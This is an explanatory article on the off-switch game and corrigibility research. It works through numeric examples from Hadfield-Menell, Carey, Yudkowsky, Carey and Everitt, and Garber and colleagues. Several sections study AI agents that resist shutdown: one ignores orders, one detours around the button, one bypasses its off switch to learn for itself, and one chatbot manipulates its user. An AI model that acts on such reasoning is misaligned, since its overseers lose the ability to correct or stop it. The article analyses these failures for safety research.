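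Rob's uncertainty can also be about facts rather than about what Alice likes. He might know that she hates noise but not that the hotel is next to a building site. If she knows about the site, her answer is as informative as before and the derivation doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a robot that knew its user's utility function exactly might still need an off switch, because it could lack an important fact that the user had and choose something she knew to be disastrous.

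### A human who sometimes errs

Real users sometimes approve what they will regret and reject what they would have enjoyed. Theorem 2 measures the effect of this when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The mean is the robot's best estimate of the action's value, and σ, the standard deviation, measures how unsure it is. The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

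Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much the probability of approval rises for a small rise in the action's value, and E[π′] is the average slope over the robot's belief. C is a *correction*, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so C means she switches it off. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so C means she lets it act.

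The proof uses a property of the normal distribution. Its density f satisfies (U − μ)f = −σ²f′. Multiplying by π and integrating by parts gives

E[(U − μ)π] = −σ² ∫ πf′ dU = σ² ∫ π′f dU = σ²E[π′].

So waiting is worth

E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

If μ is at least 0, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she switches the robot off. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so Δ is σ²E[π′] + μE[π], where E[π] is the probability that she lets it go ahead. Both results have the form given in the theorem.

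The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. When π is flat, the slope is 0 and only this loss remains. For the randomly rejected booking, it is 10 × 0.4 = 4. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions respond to the action's value. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears when σ is 0, which gives the same result as for a known reward. If she tends to approve worse actions more readily, the average slope is negative and waiting is never the robot's best option.

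For a specific kind of error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who mostly errs when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone Alice is. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, her choice approaches a coin toss. If β is 10, she approves a booking worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth −40 about 2 per cent of the time. If β is 100, the figures are 52 and 40 per cent, so her answer is very weak evidence of the booking's worth.

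The following table applies the theorem to a Rob whose best estimate is 10.

| Rob's uncertainty (σ) | Alice's errors (β) | Gain from her judgement | Loss from overruling | Incentive to wait (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 9.91 | 3.87 | 6.04 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.18 | 2.73 | −2.55 |
| 30 | 100 | 2.20 | 4.76 | −2.56 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.02 | 4.75 | −4.73 |

Rob waits only in the first row, where it is unsure and she is fairly reliable. In the other rows it books without asking. If its best estimate were negative and Δ were below 0, it would do nothing without asking. If its estimate were exactly 0, it would expect booking and doing nothing to be equally good, so waiting would be optimal however unreliable she was.

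The last row resembles an example in the paper, in which a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty that it should drive there safely, and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong with its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They add that the example depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

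The car uses its own estimates of μ, σ and β to decide whether to let someone switch it off. Most people would agree that it shouldn't let a toddler do so. But if it overestimated β for a competent adult, or was too sure of its route, then by the theorem it would have the same reason not to let her decide.

### Any belief and any rate of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to analyse the game without assuming normal distributions or a noisily rational human. Those assumptions are convenient, but a user's errors needn't follow a normal curve. They treat a human who errs as a rational player whose utility function is reversed with some probability, because a person who picks the worse of two options behaves exactly like somebody who wants the opposite. This lets them analyse the game with standard game theory, in which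 all players are rational.

They reduce the robot's decision to five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for the human (worth at least 0);
- g, its average value if it is good;
- b, its average value if it is bad, which is negative;
- r, the probability that she decides correctly if it is good;
- t, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

Switching off is worth 0 and acting is worth pg + (1 − p)b. When the robot waits, she lets a good action through with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − t, so waiting is worth

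prg + (1 − p)(1 − t)b.

Subtracting this from the value of acting shows that the robot prefers acting to waiting exactly when

p(1 − r)g + (1 − p)tb > 0.

The first term is the benefit she would block by mistake, and the second, which is negative, is the harm she would correctly prevent. (The printed version of this condition contains a misprint.)

For the hotel, p is 0.6, g is 30 and b is −20. If Alice wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good bookings and wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 30 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 13.6, which is still more than 10. If both error rates are e, waiting is worth 18 − 26e, so Rob keeps asking her as long as e is below about 31 per cent.

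The formula from Wängberg and colleagues multiplies the average value of good actions by the average rate of correct decisions. This is valid only if her errors are unrelated to how much is at stake among the good actions, and likewise among the bad ones. The formula's five numbers are therefore not always sufficient, although Wängberg and colleagues describe them as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of error. Suppose good bookings are worth 10 or 50 with equal probability, and she wrongly rejects half of those worth 10 and none of those worth 50. Her rate of correct decisions is 0.75 and the average value is 30, so the formula gives 22.5 for a good booking when Rob waits. The true figure is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 50 = 27.5. A noisily rational human also errs mostly when little is at stake, so the formula underestimates the value of waiting. The expression E[πU] is exact for any belief and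 any pattern of error, but it requires more than five numbers.

### Too much uncertainty

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer who wants a robot to leave its off switch enabled might make it very unsure of what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this has a drawback. They imagine a designer who knows from market research how much customers in general value an action. Each customer also gives the robot a rough indication of their own preferences. The designer can make the robot less certain by programming it to treat these indications as less reliable than they are.

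In simulations, the robot is most useful to its user when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. More uncertainty than that gives it a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less useful. Its usefulness drops more sharply when it has more actions to choose from.

The robot can lose value in two ways. One is by asking when it should decide. If the evidence justifies a σ of 3 but the designer sets it to 30, Rob will wait for Alice's answer when its best estimate is 10. If her β is 10, Rob will get 7.45 on average instead of the 10 it could have had by booking.

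The other is that it proposes the wrong thing. Suppose only one of ten hotels suits Alice, and it is worth 30 to her. She can veto any of the other nine, but then she gets 0. Suppose also that a remark she makes identifies the right hotel 80 per cent of the time. A Rob that gives the remark its proper weight proposes that hotel, and she gets 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average. A Rob that treats the remark as noise proposes one of the ten at random, and she gets 0.1 × 30 = 3 on average.

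Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers represent a robot's uncertainty accurately. An overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers who follow this advice can't set the uncertainty to whatever level would make the robot defer. If the evidence about a user's wishes is good and the user is unreliable, a robot with accurate uncertainty will sometimes act without asking.

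### When the robot can find out for itself

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Suppose Rob could work out the exact value of the booking from Alice's past hotel reviews. If it disabled her veto, read the reviews and booked only when the value was positive, it would expect 18, the same as if it waited for Alice and she never erred. If she errs 10 per cent of the time in each direction, waiting is worth only 15.4, so Rob would give up as much as 2.6 to read the reviews and bypass her, even though it starts out as uncertain as before and still wants only what is best for her. Clark describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends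 on where else the robot can learn what its user wants.

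## A robot whose reward model contains an error

Rob was unsure what the hotel was worth to Alice, but the true value always lay within the range Rob considered. A robot can also be unsure which of several possible rewards is right when none of them is. New evidence then only moves it from one wrong answer to another, and it may learn nothing from an order to shut down.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a small game to show this. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot infers a person's reward from what she does.

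### A plus sign in place of a minus

The robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. She recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to follow her advice.

The robot has the correct reward formula in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error makes it maximise 2 + 52θ instead. The robot does not account for the possibility of such an error. It also assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends one at random.

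| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action even if it is certain of θ, because its formula implies that the human should want that action for either value of θ. If she recommends the safe action, the robot can only treat this as a slip, so her advice doesn't change its belief about θ.

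The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of cases. In those cases her payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever she recommends, and is −1.05 with the best possible advice.

Carey then adds a shutdown button. Once the robot has started on the risky action, it reaches a state where the human can order it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order and the −2.5 remains.

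She loses utility overall in this game only because errors are fairly common. If the chance of a sign error is q, the best she can expect is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6 per cent. But a robot with the faulty formula ignores her order no matter how rare such robots are.

### Overriding the robot's decision

Suppose engineers hard-code the robot to shut down when she orders it to, whatever it calculates. She can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one anyway. A working robot earns her 1 and a faulty one 0, so she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She could raise this to 1.45 by allowing the risky action whenever θ is 0.

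This works until the robot finds a route that avoids the state with the button. The faulty robot has a reason to look for one, because it knows that she sometimes gives orders by mistake. If it puts the chance of a mistaken shutdown order at 0.3 per cent and expects (2 + 54)/2 = 28 from carrying on, it will give up as much as 0.003 × 28 = 0.084 to avoid that state. If the detour requires giving up nothing, the robot takes it, and the result is −2.5 again.

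Carey considers several repairs, including a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot then obeys, but the working robot gets the same reward and also shuts down, so the game is worth 0 to the human.

Another repair is a simple version of the correction-term method, which rewards the robot for shutting down with as much as it would have expected from carrying on once it reached the button. If the detour loses the robot a little reward, it stays within reach and the person can again expect 0.9. If the detour gains it a little, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour. A correction that kept the robot exactly indifferent would often leave its choice undefined. The person could break the ties, but there would be a tie whenever the robot's actions could affect the chance of shutdown, so she would end up making all those decisions and the robot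 would have little autonomy.

Carey would prefer a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override everything else. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the robot's reward, prior beliefs and list of actions are all wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't construct one.

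### Opiates or stimulants

The error can lie in the programmers' choice of goal, not just in a formula. Soares and colleagues describe an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers think they can correct any alarming behaviour by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

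Suppose the agent values giving people the right drug at 10 and the wrong one at 4, and considers the two drugs equally likely to be right. Guessing has an expected value of 7, so the agent would give up as much as 3 to learn which drug is right. Once it knows, it would give up as much as 10 to avoid being switched off, which it values at 0. It can learn from the programmers' protests which drug to use, but not that it should use neither.

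In the off-switch game, a robot has a positive incentive to wait only if it thinks its action might be worse than being off. The drug-giving agent is uncertain, but everything it considers possible is better than being off.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, makes a more general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose an AI considers three rewards equally likely to be the right one. Pursuing the right one would be worth 100 and pursuing a wrong one 0. People know which is right but are less capable, so they would achieve 40 without the AI. The AI could also find out which is right by studying people, which would reduce the value it achieves by 10.

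| Option | Expected value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Pursue its best guess now | 33 |
| Divide its efforts equally among the three | 33 |
| Let people shut it down and carry on without it | 40 |
| Avoid shutdown, study people, then pursue the right reward | 90 |

If the last option didn't exist, the AI would accept shutdown even though people are much less capable than it is. With that option available, it does better by staying on.

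If the AI can foresee that it will learn more about its reward, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything. Once it has learned all it expects to, it can't resolve the remaining uncertainty, so it acts on the average of the rewards it still considers possible. Its reward is then in effect known, and it has the same incentive to avoid shutdown as the coffee robot.

An AI's resistance to shutdown does no harm if its learning rule leads it to what people really want. Yudkowsky is concerned about a rule that leads it to something else, because the AI would resist attempts to correct the rule just as it resists being shut down.

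His article also considers some ways to keep the AI deferring to people. Designers might make the AI believe that it can't learn its true reward by watching people. But the AI has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour is related to that reward, and in that case watching them is informative. Designers might instead ensure that people's behaviour doesn't reveal which of the remaining rewards is the true one. But if people can do something fairly good by all of those rewards, the AI can probably do something better by all of them.

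A wrong rule also matters when a robot learns from another source instead of deferring, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned it might. When Rob bypassed Alice and read her hotel reviews, this did her no harm because Rob read them correctly. Suppose instead that Rob mistakes her complaints for praise. It still expects 18 from reading the reviews and deciding for itself, but it books exactly the hotels she would dislike, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8 to her on average. If she still had her veto, she could reject them all.

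### Wider priors

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports Russell's reply to Yudkowsky. The article's example was an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and that asks which colour they like before getting rid of them. Russell objected that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. He proposed starting with a weak prior, which rules out very little, and letting the AI converge gradually, so that it acts cautiously and asks permission while it can still learn.

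In Carey's game, a wider prior can make the faulty robot obey a shutdown order. Suppose the robot gives a 1 per cent probability to the correct formula, and still puts the chance of a mistaken shutdown order at 0.3 per cent. The person would almost always order a shutdown if the correct formula held and θ were 1. The robot gives that combination a probability of 0.5 per cent before the order and about 62 per cent after it. It then estimates the value of carrying on at about −21, so it shuts down. It also has a reason to stay within reach of the button, even if the detour carries no penalty. A probability of about a third of 1 per cent for the correct formula would be enough. But if that probability starts at exactly zero, no number of orders will raise it.

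Carey objects that designers would need to make a system uncertain about everything that could matter. No computer can feasibly reason over all possible worlds and all possible values, so designers have to use approximations, which may contain errors of their own.

Russell also argued that the prior does not need to contain the exact true reward. If it contains a reward whose pursuit gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they will probably still do far better than by their own efforts. This holds if the results differ only slightly, but a small difference in the formula does not guarantee a small difference in the results. Carey's two formulas differ by one symbol, yet they give the same action values of −50 and 54.

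Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to state would have settled far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to correct, but not one that let them correct a mistake in the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. The calculation above supports Russell when the prior includes the truth, but it can't show that a real design's prior would include it.

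Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give a more modest form of Russell's reply in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They study robots whose models include too few or too many features, meaning aspects of the world a person might care about. A robot whose model lacks a feature that matters obeys less than it should. One with extra, irrelevant features obeys more, and still achieves more for the person than a robot that obeys blindly. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

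They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot first follows a person's orders for a fixed number of steps and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model fails to predict them, the robot keeps deferring to her. In Carey's counterexample, the robot can't tell two actions apart. The person always orders the better one, and the robot records that its model predicted her perfectly. When it later acts for itself, it always performs the worse one. If the better action was shutting down, the robot has passed the test and will ignore every later shutdown order.

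### Errors in reading the person

Even a very wide prior over rewards doesn't protect against a wrong model of the person. As Clark notes, nobody can infer both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour alone. If Alice rejects a hotel, she may dislike it or have made a mistake, and Rob needs an assumption about her errors to tell which.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts, so it may conclude that the shopper likes paying more for less. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes were available, and the robot shifts its estimate strongly towards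 the opposite reward. Learning can therefore reverse the reward, as Carey's sign error does. Some mistakes about the options do less damage than others, so designers may be able to err in the safer direction.

A robot might also know that it sometimes mishears. Neth gives the example of a noisy channel that occasionally turns Alice's "yes" into "no" and the reverse. The confident Rob considers values from −10 to 90 equally likely and, without errors, gains only 0.5 by waiting. If the channel reverses a fraction e of her answers, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41e, compared with 40 for booking at once, so Rob books without asking when the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent.

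An agent's doubt about its own reasoning can also remove the reason to defer that doubt about the reward gives it. Good's theorem on free information assumes that an agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that an advanced agent would not be certain, since exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems go wrong. With any such doubt, the agent does better to refuse free information in some situations, and this can include the answer it would get by deferring.

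Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty. They model a robot that learns a person's utility from the preferences she states, which are sometimes wrong. They prove that such a robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. A standard neural network that gives a single best estimate doesn't do this. Representing uncertainty is not sufficient, however, and they leave open how an AI should keep updating in a changing world.

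### When an uncertain agent follows instructions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out the conditions an agent must meet for people to control its shutdown. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a user talking for as long as possible. It might shape the conversation so that she doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after she does. They define three properties.

- *Obedience*: if she requests shutdown, the agent and anything it has built to act for it shut down. This must hold even for requests that she would not normally make.
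- *Vigilance*: she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be better off without the agent. An agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by deceiving her or withholding information.
- *Caution*: if the agent shuts down, her expected utility is at least 0, the neutral level. A cautious agent can't protect itself by making its shutdown disastrous.

An agent with all three is *shutdown instructable*, and Carey and Everitt prove that the user's expected utility from such an agent is never below 0. A *shutdown-aligned* agent shuts down whenever a vigilant user would need it to, whether or not she asks.

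An agent that learns its reward from people aims at shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt prove that it achieves this if

- it knows her values from its observations by the time it decides;
- its decision determines whether it shuts down;
- she never requests shutdown when there is no need;
- it knows everything she has observed, apart from her values themselves.

A shutdown-aligned agent will also follow her instructions if its decision determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, it doesn't shut down in every case, and it thinks shutdown might be better whenever she requests it or isn't vigilant. The robot with the sign error fails this last condition, because it expects more from carrying on than from shutting down, whatever the value of θ. Even an agent that meets all these conditions is only guaranteed to obey the requests it receives, and might not obey if she changed her mind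 and asked for something else.

The two sets of conditions are hard to meet together, because one requires the agent to know the human's values and the other requires it to stay unsure whether shutdown is better. Both are most easily met when the request itself reveals what the human wants, as Alice's veto does. Carey and Everitt say that the conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

They also show that if the chatbot is aligned but not instructable, it could manipulate the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. It would shut down exactly when it should. But if she came to care about being obeyed, she would get −1 from this chatbot, compared with 0 if it shut down.

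Such tricks are dangerous when the agent's prior is wrong. In another of their examples, an operator wants one of three things, and an agent can manipulate her, which distorts what she reports. Manipulation brings a slightly higher reward, so the agent does it and then corrects for the distortion it expects. It gets slightly more than 2/3 if it expects the right distortion, but −2/3, which is worse than shutting down, if it expects the wrong one. An agent that doesn't manipulate her and does what she says gets 2/3 in either case.

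Carey and Everitt propose imposing obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints on whatever else the agent pursues. This guarantees a shutdown-instructable agent if one is possible. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the user's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. Hudson's transformed goal has a similar limitation, because it provides obedience but relies on the original goal for vigilance and caution. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on the user's values, but designers still have to define shutdown.

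## An assistant that knows things its user does not

Carey's faulty robot ignores its user because its reward formula is wrong. Even an assistant with the right formula and a perfectly rational user may do better by acting without her approval if it knows something relevant that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*.

In the original off-switch game, the user knows everything the assistant knows. In the new game, each player sees only part of the situation. The assistant can still act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. Both players still want the same outcome, asking carries no penalty, and the user always makes the best decision she can with what she knows.

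### The file deletion game

A user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it is. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. Running no code is worth 0, and running the code has the following values.

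| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which kind of code the assistant has. On version 1.0, approval is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Always waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

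The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The average of 1 and 2.5 is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other combination of policies does as well.

The two policies lead to different results in only one of the four cases, when a user with version 1.0 is paired with legacy code. The code works, but she would have refused it. Running it anyway adds 3 in a quarter of cases, or 0.75 on average.

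So the assistant bypasses its off switch for the user's benefit. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because the payoffs may leave out part of what she cares about. If she valued each consultation at more than 1.5, for example, she would be better off with an assistant that always waited. A designer could also rank deference above the payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presents a design that does this and proves that it is exactly corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. If that meant always waiting in the file deletion game, the user would give up the 0.75.

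### Who should decide

A player's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the situation. Without any loss, the assistant can always wait if its own observations are redundant, and can act without ever waiting if the user's are. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full situation. Rob could defer to Alice about the hotel because he knew nothing about its value that she didn't. In the file deletion game, neither player's observations are redundant.

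If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it had, it could always wait for her decision. She would approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she told the assistant her version instead, the average would also be 2, but the assistant would not need to wait for her decision.

### Why more openness can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that telling an assistant less or telling its user more can make the assistant defer less, although a designer might expect either change to make it defer more.

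In one example, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a user's program, but may introduce new ones. The user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The program is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and only the assistant can see how many.

| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

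An assistant that can distinguish all three levels waits if there are few or some bugs and acts at once if there are many. Novices approve its proposals and experts refuse them. The fix then goes ahead exactly when it helps, for an average of (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

Suppose the assistant can no longer tell "some" from "many". If it always waits, experts do best to refuse, and the average is (2 + 3 + 4)/6 = 3/2. If it waits only when there are few bugs and otherwise acts at once, the average is (2 + 3 + 4 − 1 + 2)/6 = 5/3. The second average is higher, so the less informed assistant waits in one of the three situations rather than in two.

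Telling the user more can also make the assistant wait less often. In a variant of the file deletion game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the whole number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

New information makes it possible to act in a different set of cases. The best set may require the assistant to wait more or less often, because the user also learns something from its decision to wait. In the original file deletion game, a user who receives a proposal can infer that the code is modern. If the assistant also asked about legacy code, she could no longer infer this.

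Giving an assistant a limited ability to send messages can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an assistant that can't send messages always waits, while one with two possible messages acts without asking in one of three situations. With the payoffs as printed, the second assistant could do equally well by always waiting and using one message for two situations, but slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie. With three messages, it could describe every situation and always wait.

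The user might infer nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. The two changes can still reduce waiting, and giving such a user more information can even lower the payoff. The assistant could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

The answers available to the user can also be too limited. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the user can only approve it or order a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown, the robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good and 99 rounds remain. It therefore ignores the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other action in the next. If she can also answer "wait", meaning that the robot should drop the proposal but stay on, she will order a shutdown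 only when nothing else is worth doing, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

### What Good's theorem requires

In the hotel example, Rob's reason for waiting is closely related to Good's theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Good's proof is the best known, but Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

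*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white. A coin toss selects an urn, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 on average. An agent that first learns which urn the coin selected bets only if it is the black urn, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

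The theorem requires that information is free, that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and that it maximises expected utility. Neth argues that these conditions may not hold for an AI agent, and that the agent may refuse to defer even if they all hold.

### When asking has a cost

Information is free if getting it leaves the agent's options and the value of every outcome unchanged. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel. That information isn't free, because it spoils the book. Asking people a question can also affect what they want. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that Rob might even have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy.

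More often, asking takes up the user's time and attention. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that, before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, asks whether it should shut off. It would probably never do anything unwelcome, but it would be "practically useless". Suppose 1 in 100 of its actions would be unwelcome and worth −5 to the user. A question then prevents an average loss of 0.05. If answering it is worth −0.1 to her, asking before each of 200 actions prevents a loss of 10 but causes a loss of 20.

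Dividing a long plan into small steps makes each proposal easier to judge, so the user makes fewer mistakes, but the robot has to ask more questions. Freedman and Gleave expect the best robot to skip some of these questions. It would still shut down when told to, though they are unsure whether to call it corrigible.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines private information on both sides with separate costs for asking and for overseeing. In its simplest off-switch case, asking is worthwhile if

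q(L − s) > a.

Here q is the probability that the user will have a reason to stop the action, L is the loss she would prevent, s is the utility she loses by stepping in, and a is the utility lost by asking the question. For modern code in the file deletion game, q is 0.5 and L is 5. If s is 1, the assistant should ask as long as a is less than 2.

Delay can also do harm, particularly when other agents are about to act. Suppose the hotel has one room left and somebody else's assistant may take it while Rob waits for Alice. If Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, waiting is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10, so he waits unless the chance of losing the room is above 44 per cent. If he considers values from −10 to 90 equally likely, waiting is worth 40.5 and booking is worth 40, so a 1.3 per cent chance of losing the room is enough to make him book. Agrawal, Ebadian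 and Hammond study this kind of interaction in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. Agents that would each wait if alone may all act without asking if each expects another to go first.

### When an agent doubts its own reasoning

An agent that might misinterpret evidence can do better without it. Suppose the agent in the urn example thinks it has a probability d of misinterpreting what it learns, in which case it would bet on the white urn and decline to bet on the black one. Learning before it bets is then worth 1.5(1 − d) − 0.5d = 1.5 − 2d. If d is above 25 per cent, this is less than the 1 it expects from betting at once.

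Designers can't easily remove this kind of doubt because, as Neth points out, exact updating is *NP-hard*. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems, including the travelling salesperson problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Approximate updating is NP-hard too.

This matters for deference only if the agent has to interpret the user's answer before acting on it. If Alice's "no" cancels the booking automatically, Rob can't spoil the result by misinterpreting her answer.

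### Agents that give bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory for agents that care more about bad outcomes than expected utility theory allows. If an action has three possible utilities, u₁ < u₂ < u₃, its *risk-weighted expected utility* is

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂).

P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and P₃ is the probability of getting u₃. The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², possible improvements on the worst outcome count for less.

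*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a lottery to show that such an agent may refuse free evidence. The same numbers apply to an off switch. Suppose a robot runs a pump, and running it is worth 10 a night for certain. On 11 per cent of nights an engineer is available, and a supervisor who knew the engineer was available would switch the robot off for an upgrade. The upgrade makes the night worth 20 with probability 10/11 and 0 otherwise. If the robot waits for the supervisor's decision each night, it gets 0 with probability 0.01, 10 with probability 0.89 and 20 with probability 0.10.

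An expected utility maximiser waits, because this is worth 10.9. For a robot with r(x) = x², waiting is worth only

0.99² × 10 + 0.10² × 10 ≈ 9.9,

so it runs the pump without consulting her. It would give up almost 0.1 to avoid her decision. Yet if it knew that an engineer was available, it would agree with her, since the upgrade would then be worth (10/11)² × 20 ≈ 16.5 to it.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak attributes such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. Information that can change a decision for the better can usually also change it for the worse. The possible benefit always makes up for this risk for an expected utility maximiser, but it may not for an agent that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

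This argument does not affect the original off-switch game, in which Alice never errs. Freedman and Gleave point out that asking her then secures the larger of U, the value of the action, and 0. Asking is therefore at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so an agent has no reason to refuse it, however much it dislikes risk. Risk aversion can prevent deference only when following the user's decision might turn out badly.

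### Agents without precise probabilities

An agent with *imprecise* probabilities assigns an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele change their urn example so that each of the two urns holds ten marbles, with ten black and ten white marbles split between them in unknown proportions. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

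Suppose the agent always chooses the option whose lowest possible expected utility is highest. If it doesn't know which urn the coin selected, it bets and expects a utility of 1. If it knows, it declines the bet and gets 0. It would therefore give up almost 1 unit of utility to avoid finding out.

Other decision rules have less extreme results. Bradley and Steele favour one that permits an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it to. Under this rule, an agent may listen to its user but isn't guaranteed to.

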